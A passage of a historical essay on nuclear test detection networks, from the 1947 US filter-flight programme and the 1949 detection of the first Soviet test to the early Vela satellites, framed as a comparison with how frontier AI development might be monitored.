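# Standing monitoring networks built before they were needed: nuclear test detection since 1947, and whether frontier AI could be watched the same way

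## What a monitoring network must do, and what a nuclear explosion gives off

A standing monitoring network is a set of sensors, analysts and reporting lines that runs continuously, even when no one expects the event it is built to detect to happen soon. Earthquake and tsunami networks are examples. Since 1947 governments have also built networks to detect nuclear explosions, several of them before there was a foreign bomb to detect or a treaty to verify.

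The United States set off the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico in 1945, and for most of the next two decades the nuclear powers tested mainly above ground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, in effect since 10 October 1963, forbids its parties to test in the air, under water or in space, which drove American and Soviet testing underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions of any size, according to the *Overview of the verification regime* by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to verify it, but the treaty has not entered into force. A government that signs such a treaty, or worries about a rival, needs a way to detect explosions that nobody announces. Artificial intelligence now raises a comparable problem, because much of the work on the most capable systems happens inside a few companies, out of public view.

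### A tremor near a test site

On 31 December 1992, seismometers picked up a weak tremor, of about magnitude 2.5, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union had tested many of its nuclear weapons. Russia had stopped testing by then. Establishing what had happened took several months of work, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

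A signature is any measurable effect of an activity that an outsider can record. The signatures of a nuclear explosion include ground motion and radioactive dust. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) uses "detection" to mean recognising that an event has occurred and locating its source. One instrument is rarely enough for that. A good station may record hundreds of signals a day, many of them from local sources, so analysts first have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They generally want three stations before they trust a location.

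The next thing anyone wants to know is the size. Yield is the energy that an explosion releases, and its usual unit is the kiloton, originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT and now a trillion calories, or 4.2 × 10¹² joules. The Hiroshima bomb had an estimated yield of 13 kilotons. Seismologists get from magnitude to yield with a formula that they fitted to past tests, which the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives as

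magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A depends mostly on how well the rock between the site and the stations carries the waves, and is about 4.30 for Novaya Zemlya. B is 0.75 for larger tests, which testers bury deeper, and the Council sets it at 1 for very small ones. With B at 1, a magnitude of 2.5 at Novaya Zemlya gives a yield of 10^(–1.8) kilotons, or about 16 tons, roughly one eight-hundredth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

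The formula's estimate of 16 tons assumes a device packed tightly into hard rock. A tester who sets off the device in a large cavity, a trick called decoupling, can shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70, so the true yield could be as high as a little over a kiloton. This is an outer bound, because the factor of 70 comes from a small American test in salt and there is no experience of nuclear decoupling in hard rock. It is still enough to explain why people spent months on so faint a signal.

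A network's detection threshold is the smallest event that it reliably detects. The National Research Council counts detection as reliable if there is a 90 percent chance that enough stations will detect the event to locate it. By that standard, the main seismic stations of the International Monitoring System (IMS), the network that the 1996 treaty specifies, had a threshold in 2007 of magnitude 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. The worldwide figure corresponds to an explosion of 0.22 kilotons where rock carries the waves well and 0.56 kilotons where it does not. The 1992 tremor was far below either magnitude. Around Novaya Zemlya, however, the Norwegian research centre NORSAR has shown that on most days it can rule out any event above magnitude 2.5. Seismologists can therefore detect smaller events at a place they have studied closely than a single global threshold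 suggests.

Identification means deciding what kind of event produced the signal. An underground explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, so it produces mainly compressional waves. An earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slip past each other, produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They can often skip this step, because nobody can bury a bomb ten kilometres down, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that depth or an implausible location alone ruled out over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union. Tremors next to a test site are harder to identify. In one case, seismologists had to study how waves from the area travel through the Earth's crust to fairly close stations before they could conclude that the event was a very small earthquake.

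The tremor was a false alarm, a signal that could have come from what the network was built to detect but came from something else. False alarms increase as the detection threshold falls. The world has somewhat more than 7,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or above. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a control system. They expected perhaps 100 requests a year for on-site inspections, even if they ignored everything below five kilotons, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account that the CIA later released. The IMS data centre has at times had to shut down its automatic processing of low-frequency sound because there were too many false alarms.

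The last step is attribution, or deciding who caused the event. If the tremor had been a bomb on Russian territory, this would have taken little time. A device set off from a ship in mid-ocean is harder to attribute, because the ship can leave and the traces disperse. If one country tests its device on another's soil, the physical evidence points to the host.

### What the same device would give off elsewhere

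Suppose the tremor had been a real one-kiloton test. In a tiny fraction of a second, a nuclear device splits heavy atoms such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and larger weapons also fuse light ones. The signals an outsider can record depend on the device's surroundings.

When a nuclear device explodes underground, the heat vaporises the rock next to it and the surrounding rock absorbs the light and nuclear radiation, but seismic waves escape. Waves that pass through the Earth's deep interior weaken little between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres from the explosion, so stations outside a large country can monitor tests inside it. In July 1985 a group of linked seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of only 0.25 kilotons in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away, at about thirty times the level of background noise.

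Gas also escapes from underground tests, despite efforts to contain it. Xenon, one of the products of splitting atoms, does not react with rock and seeps up through cracks. *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook*, a primer by Carrigan, Harben and colleagues that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced while the 1996 treaty was still under negotiation, gives the American rule of thumb for keeping gas in. The device should be buried deeper than about 107 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or 107 metres for one kiloton. Soviet testers had less success. Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences report that about half of the underground tests at the main site in Kazakhstan released radioactivity, as did all of those at Novaya Zemlya.

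The same device would be much harder to hide if it exploded in the air. The surrounding air absorbs its X-rays and heats up into a fireball. The fireball's surface cools and then abruptly brightens again, so a distant sensor records a very short flash followed by a longer one, which carries most of the heat. Lightning and chemical explosions do not have this pattern. Satellites carry optical sensors called bhangmeters to detect it, though thick cloud can block their view. The atmosphere stops gamma rays and neutrons before they reach any remote instrument, but the radiation sets off electric currents that emit a strong radio pulse. The blast wave fades into infrasound, which is too low for humans to hear.

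The fireball also lifts radioactive debris high into the atmosphere. This debris is the best evidence of a nuclear explosion, because no natural event that shakes the ground or the air leaves the same mixture of radioactive isotopes, and a reactor accident leaves a recognisably different one. But debris takes days to reach a sampler and shows only roughly where it came from. According to CTBTO calculations reproduced by the National Research Council, the IMS would have, on average, about a 97 percent chance of detecting debris from a one-kiloton air burst within 14 days.

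Under water the hot gas forms a bubble that swells and collapses up to three times, sending out a pulse of pressure each time. Sound travels slowest in a layer of the ocean between 500 and 1,500 metres down, and the water above and below bends sound back into that layer. As a result, underwater microphones can pick up explosions of a few kilograms from thousands of kilometres away. Coverage has gaps, because a shallow explosion vents to the air and makes no bubble pulse, and land can block the sound. Analysts also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by sound alone. Water passes energy into the seabed very efficiently, so an explosion under water registers a higher seismic magnitude than one of the same yield in hard rock. The larger of the two explosions that sank the Russian submarine *Kursk* in August 2000 registered about magnitude 3.5, which would indicate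 about 100 tons in hard rock, though the actual yield was only a few tons.

Deep space has no air to heat or to carry a blast, so X-rays and gamma rays, which air would stop almost at once, keep going. Satellites with outward-facing detectors can record the X-rays from a one-kiloton explosion at more than 100 million kilometres, a distance comparable to that between the Earth and the Sun. Closer to Earth, where some air remains, an explosion can produce a fireball visible from far away. People in Hawaii could see that of TEAK, an American high-altitude test, from 700 miles away.

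Each of these signatures has its own look-alikes. For infrasound, the CTBTO's *Monitoring Technologies* lists auroras and rocket launches among the sources.

| Signature | How far it travels | Range given by | Sensor | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves | Little loss from 2,000 to 9,000 km | National Academy of Sciences | Seismometers | Earthquakes, mine blasts, mine collapses |
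| Radioactive particles and gases | Thousands of km, with the wind | Carrigan and colleagues | Air filters and gas samplers, on the ground or in aircraft | Reactor accidents, plants that make medical isotopes |
| Sound in the ocean | Up to 10,000 km | Scoville | Underwater microphones (hydrophones) | Undersea volcanoes, oil-survey airguns, depth charges |
| Infrasound | Thousands of km | Carrigan and colleagues | Low-frequency microphones | Volcanoes, meteors, storms, rocket launches |
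| Double flash | Up to satellites in orbit | Carrigan and colleagues | Bhangmeters | Few known events |
| Radio pulse | Hard to tell from lightning beyond 1,000 km on the ground | Scoville | Radio receivers, satellites | Lightning, broadcasting |
| X-rays (in space) | Over 100 million km | National Academy of Sciences | Satellite X-ray detectors | Natural radiation in space |
| Gamma rays and neutrons (in space) | Hundreds of thousands of km, by the 1958 estimate | Scoville | Satellite radiation detectors | Cosmic radiation |

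### Three senses of "before it was needed"

The United States ordered a programme to detect foreign nuclear tests in 1947, when no other country had a bomb. Two years later, routine air sampling over the Pacific detected the first Soviet test.

The United States launched the Vela satellites from 1963 to watch for nuclear explosions in space. Both superpowers had already set off devices there, but the ban on doing so was new. The first pair of satellites went up within days of the Limited Test Ban Treaty taking effect, so the United States had designed and paid for them before there was a treaty to verify.

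About 90 percent of the IMS's 337 planned stations and laboratories were running as of May 2026, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, although the treaty the network serves is not in force. As a result, nobody can yet demand an inspection of a suspicious site under the treaty, and in 2012 the data centre had analysts on duty only during business hours.

These cases needed different justifications. The sponsors of the 1947 programme could cite only a forecast, while Vela's sponsors could point to negotiations in progress. The states that fund the IMS are paying for a system whose full powers they may never use.

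### The terms for artificial intelligence

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability means which tasks a model can complete and how reliably. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Capability is less closely related to training compute than an explosion's seismic magnitude is to its yield, and people mostly learn what a model can do by giving it tasks.

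The terms used in nuclear monitoring apply fairly well to AI. Detection would mean noticing that someone has built a model beyond some level of capability, and the threshold would be the smallest such advance that outsiders reliably notice. Identification would mean telling that model's training apart from other work done on large computers, and attribution would mean naming the developer. All of this depends on whether AI development has signatures that a permanent network could record.

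## The US long-range detection programme, 1947 to 1949

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and it had no way of telling whether another country had tested one. By 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first device, American weather aircraft were filtering dust from the air over the North Pacific on a regular schedule. At the time, the intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in 1953. Doyle Northrup and Donald Rock, who both worked in the detection programme, later wrote its history for the CIA's classified journal. They begin by asking how the programme came to be running two years before anyone expected it to have anything to detect.

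### The directive of September 1947

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group (the forerunner of the CIA), wrote to General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. Acting on suggestions from the research and intelligence chiefs of the Army Air Forces, Vandenberg proposed that his group coordinate a continuous watch for physical traces of foreign nuclear tests, and he asked Groves which instruments would work. Groves replied at the end of December that such a watch was feasible, but that the instruments and procedures still needed development and the network would need fast communications. On 14 March 1947 Vandenberg asked the War and Navy departments, the Atomic Energy Commission and the military's research board to join him in a committee to draw up a plan.

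Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker, was pressing for the same thing as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work. In April 1947 he wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere was perhaps the only way to detect another country's test. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006) credits the whole technique to his leadership. The dates suggest that he strongly promoted work already under way, and Northrup and Rock leave open whether Vandenberg acted in March at his urging.

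The committee finished its work on 30 June 1947. The Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947) sets out the committee's two objectives, which were to fix the time and place of every large explosion on earth and to establish beyond doubt whether any of them was atomic. Sound detectors and seismographs would locate the explosions. Ships and aircraft would collect water and air samples as near the scene as they could, laboratories would analyse them, and all the results would go to one control centre. The members judged that the instruments were "available, actually or potentially", and estimated that the complete network would take about two years to build.

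The committee wanted sampling flights to begin at once, before the rest of the network existed, because further tests, including American ones, would change the air's normal radioactivity. A laboratory can recognise bomb debris only if it knows that background. The committee added that these early flights might by chance pick up evidence of a real explosion, as they more or less did in 1949. Members disagreed about who should run the system, and at least one wanted a civilian body, but the committee settled on the Army Air Forces.

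David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, objected in July that two years was neither acceptable nor realistic. Strauss went to James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, who at first refused to believe that nobody was watching for Soviet tests. "Hell! We must be doing it!" he said, by Strauss's account. Strauss told him that if the armed services would not take the job, the Commission would have to ask Congress for money to buy planes and hire pilots, and Congress would then learn that there had been no monitoring. Forrestal took the matter to Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff.

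Eisenhower's directive of 16 September 1947 made the commanding general of the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, including collecting, analysing and evaluating the data. He was to use existing people and facilities as far as possible and arrange the rest with other agencies. Northrup and Rock point out that the directive provided no money and set no priority. The Air Force, which became a separate service two days later, had three squadrons of B-29 bombers modified to observe the weather, some of them flying out of Alaska, downwind of central Asia. Almost everything else the work required had to be paid for from other budgets.

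### Oppenheimer's doubts and the Sandstone tests

Three months after the directive, an advisory panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, contradicted the June committee almost word for word. According to *Invention & Technology*, the panel expressed "grave doubts" that the means of detecting a distant bomb were available "either potentially or actually". Oppenheimer expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to catch. Such a burst would also shake the ground very little, and he thought its noise might carry only a few hundred miles, a short distance given the size of central Asia.

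Planning continued despite his opinion, partly because Forrestal, by now Secretary of Defense, had written on 9 December that detection methods should be pursued vigorously and tried out at the next American tests in the Pacific. Those tests, Operation Sandstone, were due in the spring of 1948. Oppenheimer had said of the plan to collect debris, "This program is nonsense." At an Air Force meeting in March 1948, most participants still thought that only seismic detection had promise, and then only for explosions at ground level.

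Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, disagreed. Tracerlab was a small Boston firm that made radiation instruments, and it had joined the programme by chance after one of its engineers went to an Army laboratory to repair equipment and heard that a large secret order was coming. On the night after the meeting, Henriques worked out how a bomb's vaporised material behaves and concluded that it must condense as it cools and clump into particles large enough for a filter to hold, even after a burst at high altitude. The next day he showed the calculation to Edward Teller and to Roderick Spence of Los Alamos, who thought it promising.

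The detection trials at Sandstone were called Operation Fitzwilliam. The U.S. Air Force had about six weeks to prepare them and tried nearly every proposed method, according to its *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948). The three shots, X-Ray, Yoke and Zebra, yielded about 38, 48 and 19 kilotons.

| Method | Result at Sandstone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound detectors | Signals at 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Little knowledge of how sound travels through the upper air |
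| Seismographs | Signals within 500 miles | No long-range detection of air bursts; no sure way to tell a buried explosion from an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 600 miles at most | Too little debris near the ground farther out |
| Paper filters on aircraft | Debris from all three shots at great distances | The aircraft has to meet the cloud |
| Rainwater | Fairly large samples of debris | The cloud has to pass overhead while it is raining |

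Filtering large volumes of air was about a thousand times more sensitive than measuring radiation directly. It also gave laboratories a physical sample, and the Air Force concluded that only detailed chemical study of such samples could prove beyond question that an atomic explosion had occurred.

Mechanics mounted the filter unit under the B-29's fuselage, in place of the rear gun turret. It held two 8-by-18-inch sheets of the paper that the Army used in chemical-warfare work, and at cruising speed about 450 cubic feet of air passed through each sheet every minute. The unit worked erratically. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948) describes pairs of sheets exposed side by side whose readings differed by a factor of ten, because the openings were uneven. Some sheets picked up radioactivity where no debris from the tests could have arrived. Crews had exposed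 most of these low over land, and technicians had measured them within five hours of the flight, so the likely source was natural radioactivity, which fades quickly. The technicians measured nearly every sheet only once, so they could not check whether the radioactivity faded.

Conditions at Sandstone favoured detection. The Air Force knew in advance where and when the explosions would happen, and a forward headquarters steered aircraft towards the predicted path of each cloud. All three devices stood on 200-foot towers, so the trial did not directly answer Oppenheimer's point about a burst high in the air. But it showed that a filter thousands of miles away could collect enough debris to analyse, and that meteorologists could trace the debris back to its origin with what the Air Force called surprising accuracy. The wind observations also showed that aircraft should fly along a line across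 the Pacific that air from the Soviet Union crosses on its way east.

### A request for 30 million dollars

In August 1948 the Air Force set up a permanent office for long-range detection, the Office of Atomic Energy-1, or AFOAT-1. It kept part of the Sandstone equipment running as an interim network and asked for $30 million for research and development in fiscal year 1949. The request went to the Pentagon's Research and Development Board, which decided which military research to fund, and then to the board's Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Oppenheimer.

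The Sandstone results had evidently changed his mind about debris. The committee approved the sampling of nuclear debris and studies of whether seismographs could tell an explosion from an earthquake. It refused any further work on acoustic detection, which its members thought showed little promise at long range and gave more ambiguous results than radiochemistry. AFOAT-1 asked for a review by the Board's geophysics committee, but the Board stood by the atomic energy committee. The 30 million was cut to 12 million and then to 6 million.

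In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, took the dispute to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They sent the Board a memorandum, but the Board found it too vague to act on and appointed a panel of consultants to study the matter over the summer. Meanwhile the atomic energy committee, with the Air Force dissenting, recorded its belief that the programme's money would be better spent in other fields. That position was defensible in the spring of 1949, because the experts expected no Soviet bomb for years and every alert so far had been false.

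Collecting rainwater was a cheaper way to detect tests. Early in 1948, physicists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington noticed that their radiation detector read higher when it rained, because rain washes particles out of the air. Using a method from the city waterworks, the laboratory's chemists stirred aluminium sulphate into rainwater, and the sludge that settled carried the radioactive particles with it. In June 1948 one of them treated 2,500 gallons from household cisterns in the Virgin Islands and found debris from Sandstone. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who took part in the work, describe it in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. They recall that the Navy classified the resulting report Top Secret and for a time would not let two of them read it, although they had written it.

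The method could also detect past explosions. In July 1948 a chemist sampled pond water in the Aleutians and on Kodiak, an island off Alaska, and found no bomb debris. The Navy team took this to mean that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years. By April 1949 the laboratory had clean aluminium roofs of a thousand square feet on Kodiak and in Washington, with gutters and tanks to collect rain.

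The Navy scientists wanted 80,000 dollars for a network of such stations and contrasted this with the 32 million that, by their account, AFOAT-1 wanted for flying filters on B-29s. The sums are hard to compare, because Northrup and Rock describe a request about as large as AFOAT-1's as a research programme covering several methods. The Air Force objected that a roof catches nothing unless rain falls on it at the right time. Friedman and colleagues reply that the project never failed to get rain when it was needed. Nobody could have promised that in advance.

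From April 1949 a weather squadron at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska flew two missions a day, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan, returning the next day. The crews did not know what the flights were for, only that every three hours they would depressurise the aircraft so that somebody could put a new sheet of paper in a holder.

### Alert 112

After each flight, a technician measured the filter paper with a Geiger counter. Any reading above a fixed alarm level set off an alert, which AFOAT-1 treated as a possible foreign test until it could show otherwise. AFOAT-1 set the alarm level for aircraft filters at 100 counts per minute after Sandstone, then lowered it to 50 on 1 August 1949, when it had more experience of the normal background.

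By the end of that month there had been 111 alerts, which natural events such as volcanic eruptions or ordinary background variations explained. Certain B-29s also kept producing puzzling positive readings after they came home, because they had picked up contamination on flights near the Pacific tests. Friedman and colleagues remember an alert in mid-August for which their own detectors showed nothing.

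On 3 September 1949 a B-29 landed at Eielson from Japan. A filter paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave a reading of 85 counts per minute, and a second paper from the same flight soon gave 153. The alarm level had been lowered five weeks earlier. Under the old level the first paper would not have triggered an alert, but the second would have, so the change probably made little difference to the outcome.

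The report reached AFOAT-1's analysis centre in Washington shortly after dinner on the Saturday of the Labor Day weekend. Staff sent the paper to Tracerlab's new laboratory in Berkeley, California, but the journey took three days by ordinary flights. Meanwhile, the Alaska station measured the other sheet repeatedly, and staff in Washington plotted the readings as they came in. Natural radioactivity would have died away within hours. This did not, so the centre became increasingly sure that fresh fission products were in the air. A classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing, still in the room, gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

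To find out whether the plane had touched the front or the back of a radioactive cloud, AFOAT-1 sent aircraft from Alaska to Hawaii on the Sunday and from California to Alaska on the Monday, and both found radioactivity. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Weather Service flew 92 special missions, ranging from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Of these, 167 read above 1,000 counts per minute, at least twenty times the alarm level. On 9 September Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, Vandenberg's successor as head of central intelligence, gave President Truman a guarded report of "abnormal radio-active contamination" in the northern Pacific, but he was not yet sure of the cause (Burr 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*).

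**Dating the debris.** The chemists at Berkeley dissolved the papers and separated out individual fission products, among them barium, cerium, molybdenum and zirconium. Each radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate, and a bomb makes all of them within a fraction of a second in proportions that the laboratories had largely worked out already. The proportion between a fast-decaying isotope and a slow one therefore works as a clock. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms in about 2.75 days and zirconium-95 in about 64 days, so for this pair

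ratio after t days = starting ratio × 2^(–t/2.9)

After ten days the ratio has fallen to about an eleventh of its starting value, and a 10 percent error in measuring it moves the calculated date by nine or ten hours. The chemists could repeat the calculation with several pairs of isotopes. If every pair gives the same date, the isotopes formed at the same time, as they do in an explosion. A reactor makes fission products continuously over weeks or months, so its long-lived isotopes look older than its short-lived ones.

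Tracerlab also needed to know how much neptunium-239 to expect, since ordinary uranium turns into that isotope when neutrons strike it. Nobody had yet made the calibration, so Los Alamos irradiated the material for it over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. The result showed that the device had contained ordinary uranium. AFOAT-1 concluded that it was a plutonium bomb surrounded by a uranium shell, much like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

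**Independent checks.** AFOAT-1 sent a sample to Los Alamos, where Spence's group found recent fission products, probably no more than a month old. Rain fell on Kodiak during the periods 6 to 12 and 13 to 17 September, and the sludge from the tanks was far more radioactive than the filter paper the Air Force sent the Navy laboratory. The laboratory's chemists dated the fission to no earlier than about 24 August. They also separated a little plutonium, which gave about ten counts a minute.

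AFOAT-1's meteorologists expected the cloud to pass north of Scotland, so the Americans, with Truman's consent, told the British. The British sent up special flights and found the debris themselves. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September and could have missed important evidence. The British finding was valuable because it relied on another country's aircraft and laboratories, but it was less useful as a test of the alert system, since the crews already knew where and when to look.

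Meanwhile, consultants whom the Research and Development Board had appointed in the spring recommended a fiscal 1950 budget for AFOAT-1 that was smaller than the sum the office had already committed. The recommendation went through the usual approvals, and on or about 16 September the Board ordered a curb on further spending on long-range detection. By then, according to one of the leading officials at Los Alamos, 95 percent of the experts studying the debris believed that it came from a bomb. AFOAT-1 persuaded the Board's chairman, Karl Compton, to reverse the order. The programme had come close to losing money during the only fortnight in which it had anything to find. This does not show that the consultants were foolish, because secrecy kept most people in Washington from knowing about Alert 112.

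Vandenberg wanted outside judgement before anybody told the public, and the Air Force asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, to chair a review panel that included Oppenheimer. The panel heard from the laboratories and the British, considered several other explanations for the debris and found none technically likely. On 20 September it reported that the evidence fitted the explosion of an atomic bomb similar in composition to the one tested in New Mexico in 1945. The same day, CIA analysts who had no part in the inquiry issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet test.

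On 23 September officials met in the White House to settle the wording and timing of an announcement. Somebody proposed waiting a few days for more complete chemical results. Before they could decide, someone telephoned to say that a rumour of the Soviet test was already on the news wires and would be public within an hour. Truman announced that day that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", without saying how he knew. Burr thinks that Stalin was probably stunned, since the Soviet government had not known that the United States had a surveillance system. A spy in the British embassy soon told the Soviets how it worked.

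### What the network could not tell

Debris on filter paper showed that a nuclear bomb had exploded and a good deal about how it was built, but it was poor evidence of where the explosion had happened. The Bush panel could say only that it had occurred over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a band that runs from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. Attribution depended on only one country in that band being able to have built a bomb.

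Estimates of the test's date were better, though they differed in precision. AFOAT-1 gave 27 to 30 August, and Vandenberg's memorandum to the Secretary of Defense gave 26 to 29 August. *Invention & Technology* credits Tracerlab with naming midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, which was within an hour of the actual time. If Tracerlab did present that figure, the officials who briefed the government preferred a range of several days. The same magazine reports that the amount of debris and the weather gave a decent yield estimate of about 20 kilotons. However, Northrup, AFOAT-1's technical director at the time, and Rock write that nobody could estimate the yield closely without sound or seismic records.

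In September, analysts had searched the records of the Army's sound detectors and the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismographs and found nothing. Someone later went back over the sound records closely and found weak signals from two stations. These put the explosion near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, at about one in the morning Greenwich time, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. According to Burr, the analysts could apparently locate the explosion to within 100 miles and time it to within ten minutes. But Burr notes in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* that AFOAT-1 had ranked the true site as one of the less likely areas.

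The sound detectors, on which the Board had refused to spend more money, supplied the facts that the debris could not. This mostly vindicated AFOAT-1 on the budget question. But the detectors had failed to raise the alarm, much as the committee had predicted, because their signals were too weak for anyone to notice until the filters had shown that there was something to look for. The case for paying for them was that they would fill in the details after another method had given the alert, and the planners had been slow to see this. The Air Force admitted that during the rush before Sandstone it had treated each technique as a complete method of detection and had given little thought to how the methods might work together.

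After Truman's announcement, the Air Force got the money for a fuller network of radiological, acoustic and seismic stations. When the Soviet Union tested its second device in September 1951, the acoustic stations located the test very near its true site. But the preliminary analysis got the date wrong by a day and missed the uranium-235 in the bomb.

No improvement of this kind could have given warning before the first Soviet test, because a filter collects debris only after a bomb has exploded. During the four years in which Soviet scientists built their bomb, the US government depended on estimates. Groves and Oppenheimer thought in 1947 that the Soviet Union was about ten years from a bomb, and naval intelligence thought 1952 was the earliest date. Hillenkoetter told Truman in July 1948 that a test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The agencies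 repeated that judgement in July 1949, six weeks before the explosion, adding that the earliest date might be mid-1951 if the Soviet Union was using only one method to make its bomb fuel.

In October Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the estimate had been off by only a few months. This is nearly true if the error is measured from mid-1950, the date he had called remotely possible, but the most probable date, 1953, was wrong by almost four years. When the committee's chairman read the 1953 estimate aloud, one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA already had some of the missing evidence. Its officers had obtained details of a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that was distilling calcium, a metal needed to extract uranium from its ore, but the analysts who wrote the estimates did not take this into account. No one yet knew how much the Soviet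 Union had learned from its spies inside the American bomb project.

If the Air Force had planned around the most probable date and allowed the two years that the 1947 committee thought necessary, it would have begun work in mid-1951 and had no filters over the Pacific in September 1949. Strauss and Vandenberg had no better forecast than the analysts did. Strauss wanted a detection system because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and his case did not depend on the date.

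AFOAT-1 did look for an earlier sign of a bomb programme. Making plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that stays in the atmosphere, and by 1951 the office was measuring its level to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Analysts first had to subtract what the United States and its allies had released, and they did not know exactly how the gas spread through the air.

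## The Vela satellites, 1959 to 1984

The aircraft that detected the first Soviet test collected debris carried by the wind. A bomb set off tens of thousands of kilometres above the Earth would leave almost no debris for a filter to catch, and would cause no blast wave or tremor. By the end of 1958 the difficulty of detecting such a test had become a diplomatic problem. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended testing on trust while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, and the scientists advising the talks had not recommended any particular way to detect a test in space.

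### The case for starting before a treaty

In January 1959 Christian Herter, the Under Secretary of State, asked James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, to convene a panel of experts. *Letter From Herter to Killian* describes two options. The United States could press for detection rules based on what scientists already knew, or it could leave them out of the treaty and give an international control commission a fixed period to develop a system, with a right to withdraw from the treaty if the commission could not agree on one. The Defense Department did not want any detection rules yet. Herter also wanted to know whether either side could run useful tests in space within the next four to eight years.

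Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired the panel, whose recommendations of 26 March 1959 appear in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). The panel first recommended that someone take direct responsibility for designing a detection system and developing its instruments, a need it called "independent of any pending decisions" on nuclear testing. It also asked what satellites the United States would need to gather intelligence on Soviet tests in space if such tests were legal. The government would have to check compliance if the Geneva talks produced a ban, and it would want to know what Soviet designers were learning if the talks failed. Much the same instruments would serve both purposes.

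There were respectable reasons to wait before building satellites. Panofsky (1959) reported in *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian* that ground stations could detect a small unshielded bomb 100,000 kilometres away, both by its direct light and by the glow its X-rays would cause in the upper atmosphere. But a tester could hide the X-rays, and perhaps only one station would have a line of sight to an explosion 50 to 200 kilometres up. Satellites could close these gaps, but they looked very expensive. Experts in Geneva had agreed on a scheme that combined ground instruments with satellites in low and high orbits and others orbiting the Sun.

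George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, thought this scheme fantastically complex. By about June 1960, as he wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky*, work at Lockheed suggested that four low satellites could replace a larger number of high ones, at a cost nearer $100 million than $1 billion. The low satellites would look for gamma rays from bomb debris trapped in the upper atmosphere. He also guessed that countries could suspend deep-space tests for years without fear of cheating, because such tests would be so costly and difficult.

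The Defense Department gave the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. ARPA's Project Vela covered explosions underground, near the surface and in space, and its satellite branch was called Vela Hotel. The Air Force hired a contractor to build the satellites, then launched them and received their data. The Los Alamos laboratory, whose scientists knew what radiation a bomb emits, designed the detectors. Sandia, an engineering laboratory in Albuquerque, designed the electronics that selected which signals to record. Conner, who led the Los Alamos group responsible, describes this division of labour in *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research* (1977).

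The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA met on 15 December 1960 to start a joint satellite programme. Three months later, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, Fisk expected a substantial ability to detect unshielded five-kiloton explosions at high altitude, provided that Vela's research produced the expected results within three years. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*, the Commission's laboratories spent 1961 and 1962 developing detectors and flying experimental versions on the Air Force's Discoverer satellites, before there was a Vela satellite to carry them.

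### Two satellites on opposite sides of the Earth

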